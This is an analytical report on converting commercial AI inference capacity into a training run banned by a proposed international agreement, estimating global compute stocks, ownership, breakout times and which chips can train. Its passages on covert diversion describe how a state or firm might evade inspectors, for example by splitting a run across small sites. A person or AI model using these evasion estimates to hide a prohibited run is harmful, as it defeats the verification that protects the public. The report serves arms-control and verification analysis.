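# Converting commercial AI inference capacity into a prohibited frontier training run

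## What conversion means and why an AI agreement would leave the capacity in place

Converting AI capacity means taking computing hardware that runs finished AI models for customers and using it to train a new model that an agreement or law forbids. This would be possible because most proposals to halt frontier training, the training of the most capable general-purpose models, would let data centers keep using their hardware to serve the models that existed when the halt began. A government or company that later chose to break the rule would already have most of the equipment it needed. The amount of warning others got would depend on how much of that capacity could be converted and how quickly.

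No agreement of this kind is in force in December 2026, so any analysis has to work from proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty, with definitions, articles and commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, and the draft is correspondingly strict.

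### Training, inference and the machines

A present-day AI model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, called weights. Training sets the weights. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot, and it doesn't change the weights.

Developers train models in two broad stages. In pre-training, which takes a long time, the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates many attempts at tasks and the developer's software updates it on those that score well. Generating the attempts is a kind of inference, so RL would be hard to classify under an agreement that tries to separate training from inference.

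Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Operators mount them in racks, cabinets that can hold dozens of accelerators each, and link the racks with fast networks. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. These totals are enormous; 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations.

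Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. They leave out memory and networking, which they consider less important than raw speed. That omission is probably fair for a treaty's bookkeeping but more doubtful for conversion, since a fast chip can still be awkward to train on.

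### What a training limit looks like

Under the MIRI draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more compute than the main limit allows, many of them with openly released weights. A treaty can't recall those weights, but it can forbid people from modifying them on a large scale.

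DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the draft agreement's main limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms and data, which make each FLOP go further every year. They would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those capabilities before training.

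Computing power also has a practical advantage, which is that inspectors can find and count it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that large clusters are physically conspicuous and that chips cannot be copied the way data and algorithms can. One company, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced chips.

A FLOP limit is hard to enforce unless someone knows where the chips are. The draft therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared facility, listed on a register that each state must submit within 120 days and update at least every 90 days. Verification inside the facility could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of the operator's declared work. By industrial standards this threshold is very low, since three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building or a single modern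 rack would exceed it.

The threshold of sixteen H100s is based on how long training runs would take. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which runs at twice the 16-bit rate, and 50% utilization, or half of the chip's peak speed. One H100 then performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so sixteen of them need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster just under the threshold could finish small training runs quickly, but a prohibited one would take so long that it would hardly be worth doing.

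None of this is close to adoption. The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, are talking about AI but are not publicly negotiating a cap on training. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

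At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The only concrete commitment Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described afterwards was that humans should take part in any major military decision (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

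### Why inference would go on, and what stopping it would cost

The surest way to prevent conversion is to switch the machines off, but Scher and colleagues decided against it. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country bent on building superintelligence might need a decade or more to assemble the infrastructure. If the chips stay in place, they write, it might move "quickly". They accepted this large loss of warning time for partly economic and partly diplomatic reasons.

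A shutdown would end the use of existing models that the draft treats as safe enough to keep. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that millions of people use frontier models. They would lose those services on the day the shutdown took effect, as would every business that has built its work around them. Scher and colleagues don't estimate the economic loss, but their 2025 hardware price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s implies that the accelerators in a single site of 100,000 cost around $3.1 billion, excluding the building, network and power supply. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would require a government that seized such property to compensate its owners, and the draft suggests this route for consolidating privately owned chips.

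The diplomatic reason may matter more. The draft offers countries that join permission to keep and use AI chips under supervision, while members would by default refuse to sell any chips to countries outside. A treaty that shut everything down would have no comparable incentive to offer. Scher and colleagues also think inspectors could track chips and check their use well enough, so they don't think the longer warning time from a shutdown would clearly justify its drawbacks.

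Under this permission, the operator must power off a set of chips if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that it is not being used for training. The draft also rests on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expected that judgment to weaken, and they write that governments have to control inference as well as training once a model can automate much of AI development. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a treaty signed now might have to ration inference from the start. That would leave less serving capacity in operation, and so less that could be converted at short notice.

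### Breakout time and its two finishing lines

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to convert its civilian plants and produce the material for a first bomb. Scher and colleagues use the term for the time from when a group first tries to create a superintelligence until it succeeds. Nobody can estimate that time with much confidence, because nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take. An easier quantity to estimate is the sum of the conversion delay, which runs from the order to convert until the prohibited run is under way, and the duration of the run up to a stated endpoint.

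Breakout time depends heavily on the choice of finishing line. One candidate is the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP. Under the assumptions that produced the sixteen-chip rule, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 10^20 useful operations per second, so it would reach that limit in 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. For further training of an older model, where the limit is 10^23 FLOP, the figure is about 17 minutes. These times are lower bounds, because Scher and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic and a large cluster loses time to faults and communication. Even so, the run is so short that conversion delay makes up practically all of the breakout time to this line.

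The other line is a model beyond today's best, which is what a party would break an agreement to get. Hardly anyone would risk sanctions for a new model at 10^24 FLOP when stronger ones were already free to download in 2025. The length of the training run matters much more for reaching this second line. As an illustration, a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, would take the same 100,000 H100-equivalents nearly four months. Other governments could notice and respond in that time, whereas a three-hour run at the limit would end before most of them could act.

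A halt would hold the second line roughly still, since no one else could lawfully train a better model, but the computing needed to reach it might still fall. The draft cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements have cut the FLOP required for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If secret or tolerated research kept up that pace for two years, the four-month run would shrink to about two weeks. This possibility is the main argument for the draft's most contentious feature, its ban on much AI research.

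### Open exit and secret diversion, states and firms

In overt conversion, a party openly leaves the agreement or stops obeying it, and puts as much capacity as it likes into the run. In covert diversion, a party stays in the agreement and secretly diverts capacity to the run. Inspection deals mainly with covert diversion. Scher and colleagues say that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones.

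Under their draft agreement, a state must give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and, during those months, hand over its registered chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A state that complied would have nothing left to convert. The concern is a state that ignores the clause. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building weapons despite the sanctions that followed. The draft provides for measures against such a state that range from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centers. The outcome then depends on whether other states can act before the training run reaches the second line.

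An operator secretly diverting capacity to a prohibited training run has to keep serving customers while cameras and inspectors watch, so it can divert only part of its capacity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect most attempts to break a training ban to take this form. In their scheme, a data center shows compliance by accounting for enough of its chip-hours that too few remain unexplained for a violation. The share it must account for depends on the size of the prohibited run. At the draft's rates, reaching the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours, and a site of 100,000 H100s logs 876 million in a year. To rule out a single breach of that limit over the year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's work. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to detect because it would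 leave close to a third of the year's hours unexplained.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several small sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, might carry out one large run together. A single site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would pass the legal limit in two or three days but would need more than six years to reach the second line, 10^27, so small sites matter for that line only in combination.

States and firms also face different constraints on conversion. A firm has the machines, the engineers and often the models, but unlike a state, it cannot withdraw from a treaty. Its government has promised not to permit forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a firm that converted openly would be breaking the law. Acting alone, it is largely limited to covert diversion, and it would have to hide this from a regulator with search powers that no foreign inspector has. A domestic ban would put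 firms in the same position without a treaty. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes one such proposal in the United States, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry.

A state, by contrast, can change the law, expel inspectors and order companies to hand over their clusters, but it usually does not own the clusters, and the MIRI draft would leave large data centers in private hands. Its conversion delay therefore includes the time needed to commandeer the machines and get help from the people who run them. A state whose companies cooperate willingly avoids most of that extra time. Scher and Thiergart design their checks against a similar case, a well-resourced government that already plays a major role in its country's AI development.

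## How much AI compute is in commercial use and who controls it

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch, a research institute that counts AI hardware from public evidence, thinks only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running then, because operators need weeks or months to install what they buy.

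The stock is much larger now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an overview that includes findings from November 2026, capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that rate through 2026, companies have now bought about 52 million H100-equivalents and are running between 31 and 42 million. This is an extrapolation, so the true figure could lie well outside that range. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold less than a third of one percent of the running stock.

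Sales are still accelerating, though less than in 2023. Epoch AI finds that each quarter adds about 2.5 times as much capacity as the same quarter a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The total in gigawatts is less certain. In late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the capacity to supply the computers themselves), or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The *Methodology* for Epoch AI's map of these centers puts its coverage at 46% of the world's running AI compute. Scaling up to the whole world gives about 34 gigawatts of IT power and 44 gigawatts overall, the latter being four times New York City's peak demand. But the coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 79%, which would put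 IT power between 20 and 52 gigawatts. Actual consumption is lower, typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

### How the counts are made

One way to count AI chips is to start from sales revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits Nvidia's reported revenue among chip models, using the company's remarks to investors, and divides by estimated prices. Epoch then converts the counts to H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft uses 16-bit, but the difference rarely changes the count, since most chips get about the same speedup from using 8-bit.

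According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most of the resulting intervals is about twice the lower end, and the estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the weakest. The count omits chips from smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips. To divide Nvidia's chips among owners, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for ownership relies on Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each customer's capital spending.

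The other method uses satellite images. Modern AI data centers give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside, and Epoch counts the units and their fans. It converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products, then estimates IT power from that capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, seven towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

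The satellite method can produce errors. Epoch's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because the team had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, and Epoch misses many sites under 100 megawatts. The method is also only a partly independent check on the sales method, because Epoch often infers the chips inside a building from its owner's purchases and calculates the 46% coverage figure by dividing by its own sales total.

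A single developer's compute can be estimated from its power capacity or its cloud spending. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides that power among the chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill is similar, at 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic is less certain. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's.

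### The United States and China

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If those shares hold for the extrapolated running stock, the United States has 22 to 30 million H100-equivalents and China has 3 or 4 million. The only figure found for Europe is a rough 5%, from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which is part of a scenario project.

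China's share looks smaller in the ownership data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, for which Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median brings China to around 8%, which closes most of the gap between the two figures. This complicates an arms-control count because perhaps a third of the country's compute arrived through channels that nobody officially recorded.

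China can't quickly close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, so the Chinese site needs about two and a half times as much power for the same nominal speed.

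Still, 3 or 4 million H100-equivalents is 30 or 40 times the 100,000 in the example above. A chip shortage would limit how large a training run China could attempt and how many at once, but it wouldn't prevent China from converting inference capacity to training. The bigger obstacle may be where the chips are and how many companies hold them.

### Owners and tenants

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share located in the United States is nearly the same, but this is a coincidence, because these companies also build data centers abroad and many other firms own chips inside the United States.

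The company that owns AI chips is not always the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips, and outside customers use much of what Google owns. The table compares the largest firms with China and with CoreWeave, a cloud provider much smaller than the five giants. The ranges for the AI developers are 90% intervals from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The rows overlap because rented chips count toward both the renter's total and the owner's.

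| Company or group | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google, whole company | about 5 million | Owner; about half goes to its cloud business |
| Meta, whole company | about 2.3 million | Owner; also rents from others |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Tenant |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Uses part of Google's stock |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Tenant |
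| Chinese companies combined | just over 1 million, without smuggled chips | Mostly owners; some also rent abroad |
| CoreWeave | roughly 0.6–0.8 million | Owner that rents to others |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Owner |

The CoreWeave figure is a conversion from the 850 megawatts of active capacity in Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, at the efficiency Epoch assumes for Nvidia hardware. The lower end applies if the 850 megawatts includes cooling. Although CoreWeave is smaller than the largest cloud companies, it has more than half as much compute as all Chinese companies had bought through official channels. It rents its compute to customers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and these customers, rather than CoreWeave, have the models and the training staff.

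The owner of an AI cluster, or a contractor that runs the building, controls physical access, electricity and the network, and can cut a customer off. A customer who rents a whole cluster decides what runs on it, and could start a training run remotely if the hardware is suitable. The owner would be well placed to notice a change in power use or network traffic, so a secret run on rented machines needs an owner who is complicit or isn't monitoring for such changes.

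Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each own machines and train frontier models, so they would not need another company's consent to convert inference capacity to training. SpaceXAI also owns the Colossus 1 site, which Epoch AI lists Anthropic as using.

Developers do not control all the capacity that serves their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own machines, and Epoch notes that a developer may be unable to move these machines to research. The outside capacity serving OpenAI's models could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Hosted services account for about a tenth of Anthropic's compute. A government that wanted those machines would have to get them from the cloud companies and might also need the developers' engineers.

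This division between developers and landlords may not last. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing sets out plans for the company to have its own data centers. So far it has relied mostly on leasing. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. When a developer builds its own site, there is no landlord who might notice a prohibited training run there.

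National totals are complicated by cross-border rentals, and Epoch AI's figures for China leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch explains that current American rules generally allow these rentals, subject to screening and limits on use. Beijing could order a company to start a forbidden run on machines it rents abroad, but it could not stop the owner or the host government from switching them off. Rented foreign capacity is therefore most useful for a secret run and of little use once the violation is open. Similarly, Washington can give orders to an American company that has a data center abroad, but the building is within reach of the host country's police.

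### What the machines do

Most AI compute probably doesn't serve frontier developers. The three developers in the table, together with Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab, used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch thinks was probably less than half of what was running. The rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run openly released models and generate images, among other things. Third-party estimates put recommendation at about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. A ban on frontier training would leave all of this compute running too, so a state could try to convert considerably more than the well-known chatbots use.

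Developers must divide their machines between serving customers and research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a ratio of roughly 60 to 40. These are shares of spending, which correspond only loosely to shares of chip-hours.

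Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of new models, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. If that held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A developer could therefore train one prohibited model of about the usual size while keeping most of its chips on their existing work.

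*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by having developers cut the share of compute that goes to making models more capable and publish how they divide the total, perhaps every two weeks. It includes an example breakdown for a company that isn't slowing down, with figures that are illustrations, not measurements of any company. In the example, research on capabilities takes 64% of compute, including experiments, data preparation, training and the inference that supports them. Serving customers takes 21%, including 2% whose output goes back into training, so the paper counts 66% in total toward capabilities. Filters against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle.

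Idle capacity here means spare machines, equipment that is down, and new racks not yet in use. Even a 7% idle share of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Those machines would be scattered and some would be broken, so nobody could simply switch them on as a cluster.

### How a training limit enlarges the serving fleet

With pacing, the illustrative company cuts capabilities research to 20% of its compute and raises serving to 51%. The same shift in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would raise serving from about 370,000 H100-equivalents to about 890,000. The company would not need to buy any chips, because it could serve paying customers with the machines it may no longer use for research.

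The actual splits suggest a smaller change. If a developer already uses 40% or 50% of its compute for serving, as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did in 2025, moving all the rest to serving would multiply its serving fleet by 2 or 2.5 at most. The MIRI draft would shift more compute to serving than Dean and Larsen's proposal, since it bans much AI research outright. Under either, a strict limit could roughly double the hardware that developers describe as serving capacity. The added machines would be those used for research and training until the limit took effect, which are presumably the easiest to convert back to training.

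Customers might not want enough inference to use all the capacity, even at lower prices, which would leave some machines idle. Idle machines could still be used in a prohibited run unless someone removed them or locked them down. Developers might also order less, but capacity they have already contracted for would keep arriving for some time. The stock available for conversion would probably keep growing after training stopped, unless an agreement also restricted new chips or required operators to retire old ones.

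## Which inference chips can also train a large model

Nearly all the AI chips now in use could train a large model, including most of those sold for inference. Their total in H100-equivalents is a fair first measure of how much training they could do. Epoch AI considers the unit most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the main limit. But some designs train more slowly because of their memory or number formats, and a few are impractical for training.

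### What training adds

To answer a request, an accelerator runs a forward pass, which sends the input through the model's layers to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The accelerator can discard most of each layer's intermediate results, called activations, once the next layer has used them.

Training begins with the same forward pass. The software then compares the prediction with the real text and works backward through the layers, calculating how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for every token, compared with 2 for inference. The backward pass also uses the activations, so the chips have to store them.

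The backward pass produces the gradient, a correction for every weight, and a program called the optimizer applies these corrections. Adam, the usual optimizer, smooths them with two running averages for each weight, which stay in memory for the whole run.

Each correction that training makes to a weight is tiny compared with the weight, so rounding can leave the weight unchanged. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, even though they do most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers or smaller. Inference doesn't change the weights, so operators can compress them to 8 bits or even 4.

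### Memory for a trillion-parameter model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model. A real service needs more because it also stores cached data for every conversation in progress.

Conventional training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemizes these as 2 for the working weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the master copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two averages. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s, before storing any activations.

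Activations can take more room than everything else in memory combined. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model with 685 billion parameters. Training it on 256 GPUs without any memory savings would take 199.5 gigabytes per GPU, 131 of them for activations. Reordering one calculation saves 26 gigabytes, storing some activations in 8 bits saves 16, and recalculating those that take little compute instead of storing them saves 42. Keeping Adam's averages in 16 bits saves another 10 to 12. If the savings add up in full, about 104 gigabytes remain. That fits in an H200, which has 141 gigabytes, but not in an H100. An operator with only H100s would have to spread the model over more of them or move some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory.

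These memory requirements would not stop a large site. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 8,000 terabytes of accelerator memory, 500 times what the trillion-parameter model needs before counting activations. Memory affects how the operator divides the model among chips, but it is a serious obstacle only when each chip has very little.

### What low-precision training changes

Newer methods need fewer than 16 bytes per parameter. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 7 by storing master weights in 24 bits, gradients in 16 and each of Adam's averages in 8. Discarding each piece of the gradient as soon as the optimizer has used it cuts it to 5. The trillion-parameter model would then need 88 H100s at 7 bytes or 63 at 5, before activations. The paper reports no measurable loss of quality, but none of its tests came near a trillion parameters; the language model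 it fine-tuned had 8 billion. Discarding gradients early also doesn't work when developers add up gradients over several batches before each update, which is common in large runs. The less aggressive methods in *M+Adam* (2026) take 8 to 10 bytes.

For conversion, the move to 8-bit arithmetic probably matters more than the memory it saves. Inference chips have very fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which was of little use for training when training needed 16 bits. Epoch AI reports that major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats.

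Four-bit training is less proven. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in its own 4-bit format. The model's error stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training. Assuming 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just under the MIRI draft's main limit and less than a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026), an October comparison of training recipes, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs or for other companies' 4-bit formats.

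### General accelerators

Most deployed chips are general accelerators, which companies use for both training and inference. They include the main data-center GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Amazon's Trainium and Google's larger TPUs. These chips can be used for training without modification. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* shows that developers have trained well-known models on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Amazon used both Trainium and Nvidia hardware for its Nova Pro model.

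Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five suppliers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025, measured by computing power. Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the total. The other figures imply shares of about 22% for Google, 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for Huawei. Of the five, only Google was shipping inference-optimized chips in large numbers, so general accelerators made up at least 78% of the total.

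The table compares some current and recent chips. The last two columns give the number of chips needed just to hold a trillion-parameter model in memory, at 1 byte per parameter for serving and 16 for training.

| Chip | 8-bit speed, in H100-equivalents | Memory | To serve | To train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 13 | 200 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 144 GB | 7 | 112 |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2.3 | 192 GB | 6 | 84 |
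| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2.6 | 216 GB | 5 | 75 |
| Google TPU 8i | about 2.6, if 8-bit runs at half the 4-bit speed | 288 GB | 4 | 56 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 GB | 2,000 | 32,000 |

Microsoft's Maia 200 and Google's TPU 8i are inference chips, but both are faster and have more memory than the H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024.

### Chips tilted toward inference

The simplest case is the Nvidia H20, which can train a large model, but slowly. Nvidia designed it for China and limited its arithmetic speed to about 15% of an H100's to satisfy US export rules, so matching one H100 in training would take nearly seven H20s. Epoch AI cites an estimate of a million H20s shipped in 2024, and Nvidia's sales in early 2025, before the US government stopped them, suggest another 400,000. Together these equal about 210,000 H100s, which is only about 1% of the world total at the end of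 2025 but twice the 100,000 in the earlier examples.

The Maia 200's number formats make it difficult to use for training. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes the chip as an inference accelerator with circuits made for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Matrix multiplication is the bulk of the work in any model, and according to Glenn K. Lockwood's online technical notes, also titled *Maia 200*, the chip's engine for it has no 16-bit mode. A separate engine handles 16-bit work.

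heise online's *Microsoft Azure* reproduces Microsoft's own comparison, in which the Maia 200's 16-bit speed is a quarter of its 8-bit speed rather than the usual half. But Trainium3, which Amazon builds for training, has nearly the same ratio, and even in 16-bit arithmetic a Maia 200 is nominally faster than an H100. A developer who can train mainly in 8 bits would lose even less speed. Software might be the bigger obstacle, since the developer would have to write and debug training programs for a chip that Microsoft designed to serve models.

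Google has separated its training and inference chips more deliberately. Epoch AI classes the v5e and v6e TPUs as optimized for inference and the v5p and v7 as focused on training, though Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists the v7, or Ironwood, for both. The eighth generation, new in 2026, has separate chips for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i). According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the 8i has 80% of the 8t's 4-bit speed, a third more memory and three times as much fast memory on the chip itself.

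Although training needs a lot of memory, Google's inference TPU, the 8i, has eight stacks of it while the training version has six (ServeTheHome, 2026). Generating text one token at a time takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so designers give inference chips more memory and bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. This makes training on the 8i more expensive per operation, but the chip can still do it. Google Cloud also markets the 8i for reinforcement learning, though that may mean it generates the attempts while other chips update the weights. The two versions also have different network layouts, which could matter more than the chips' arithmetic.

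Huawei is harder to place. Epoch AI's figures cover the Ascend 910B and 910C, which are general accelerators, and don't include separate inference versions.

### Hardware that is impractical for training

Nvidia obtained the Groq 3 through a deal with the startup Groq that was effectively an acquisition. Each chip has 500 megabytes of memory, all on the chip itself, where reading is extremely fast. A rack of 256 chips therefore has 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as a single TPU 8i. Holding a trillion-parameter model takes eight racks for serving and 125 for training, again not counting memory for activations.

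A rich operator could buy 125 racks, so memory alone doesn't make training impossible. At 5 bytes per parameter, 40 racks would be enough. But the operator would have to split the model into many thousands of pieces, fit the activations in memory and keep all the pieces exchanging data, on chips designed for inference. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* gives a speed of 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second per chip, so the 32,000 chips in 125 racks would have only as much computing power as about 19,000 H100s.

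Scher and Thiergart similarly think developers could repurpose some inference chips for training, such as Amazon's Inferentia, while others, including Groq's, may be too inflexible. Relying on on-chip memory doesn't by itself make a chip unsuitable for training. Cerebras's chips also rely on it, but each is the size of a whole silicon wafer, and the company has trained and published models on them.

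The most restrictive design builds a finished model's weights into the circuits. The chip can't change those weights, so it can't train that model, and the owner has to replace the hardware to run a better one. Epoch AI's survey of smaller chip suppliers doesn't include any company that makes such chips.

### Shares of the installed base

At the end of 2025, chips that are impractical for training almost certainly provided less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Groq told investors that it expected $500 million of revenue that year. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products was $111 billion in the nine months to October.

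The share of chips tilted toward inference is less certain, because Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs of each kind it has. Google's stock of about 5 million H100-equivalents includes some Nvidia GPUs. If half of that stock was inference TPUs, then inference TPUs and H20s together made up about 14% of the world total. If all of it was, they made up 26%. General accelerators therefore made up at least 73% of the total, and probably nearer 85%. Chips that Epoch AI doesn't count, such as Microsoft's and Meta's own, are probably less than 10% of the world total and could shift these shares by a few points.

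The supply of inference-only hardware is growing from a very small base. StorageReview reports that Nvidia has Groq 3 racks in full production, and according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*, they began shipping in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of schedule. Each rack can do about as much arithmetic as 155 H100s, so Nvidia would have to ship more than 3,300 of them to equal 1% of the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents sold so far. Nvidia sells the racks for use alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs, so a site that buys them is likely to have general accelerators too.

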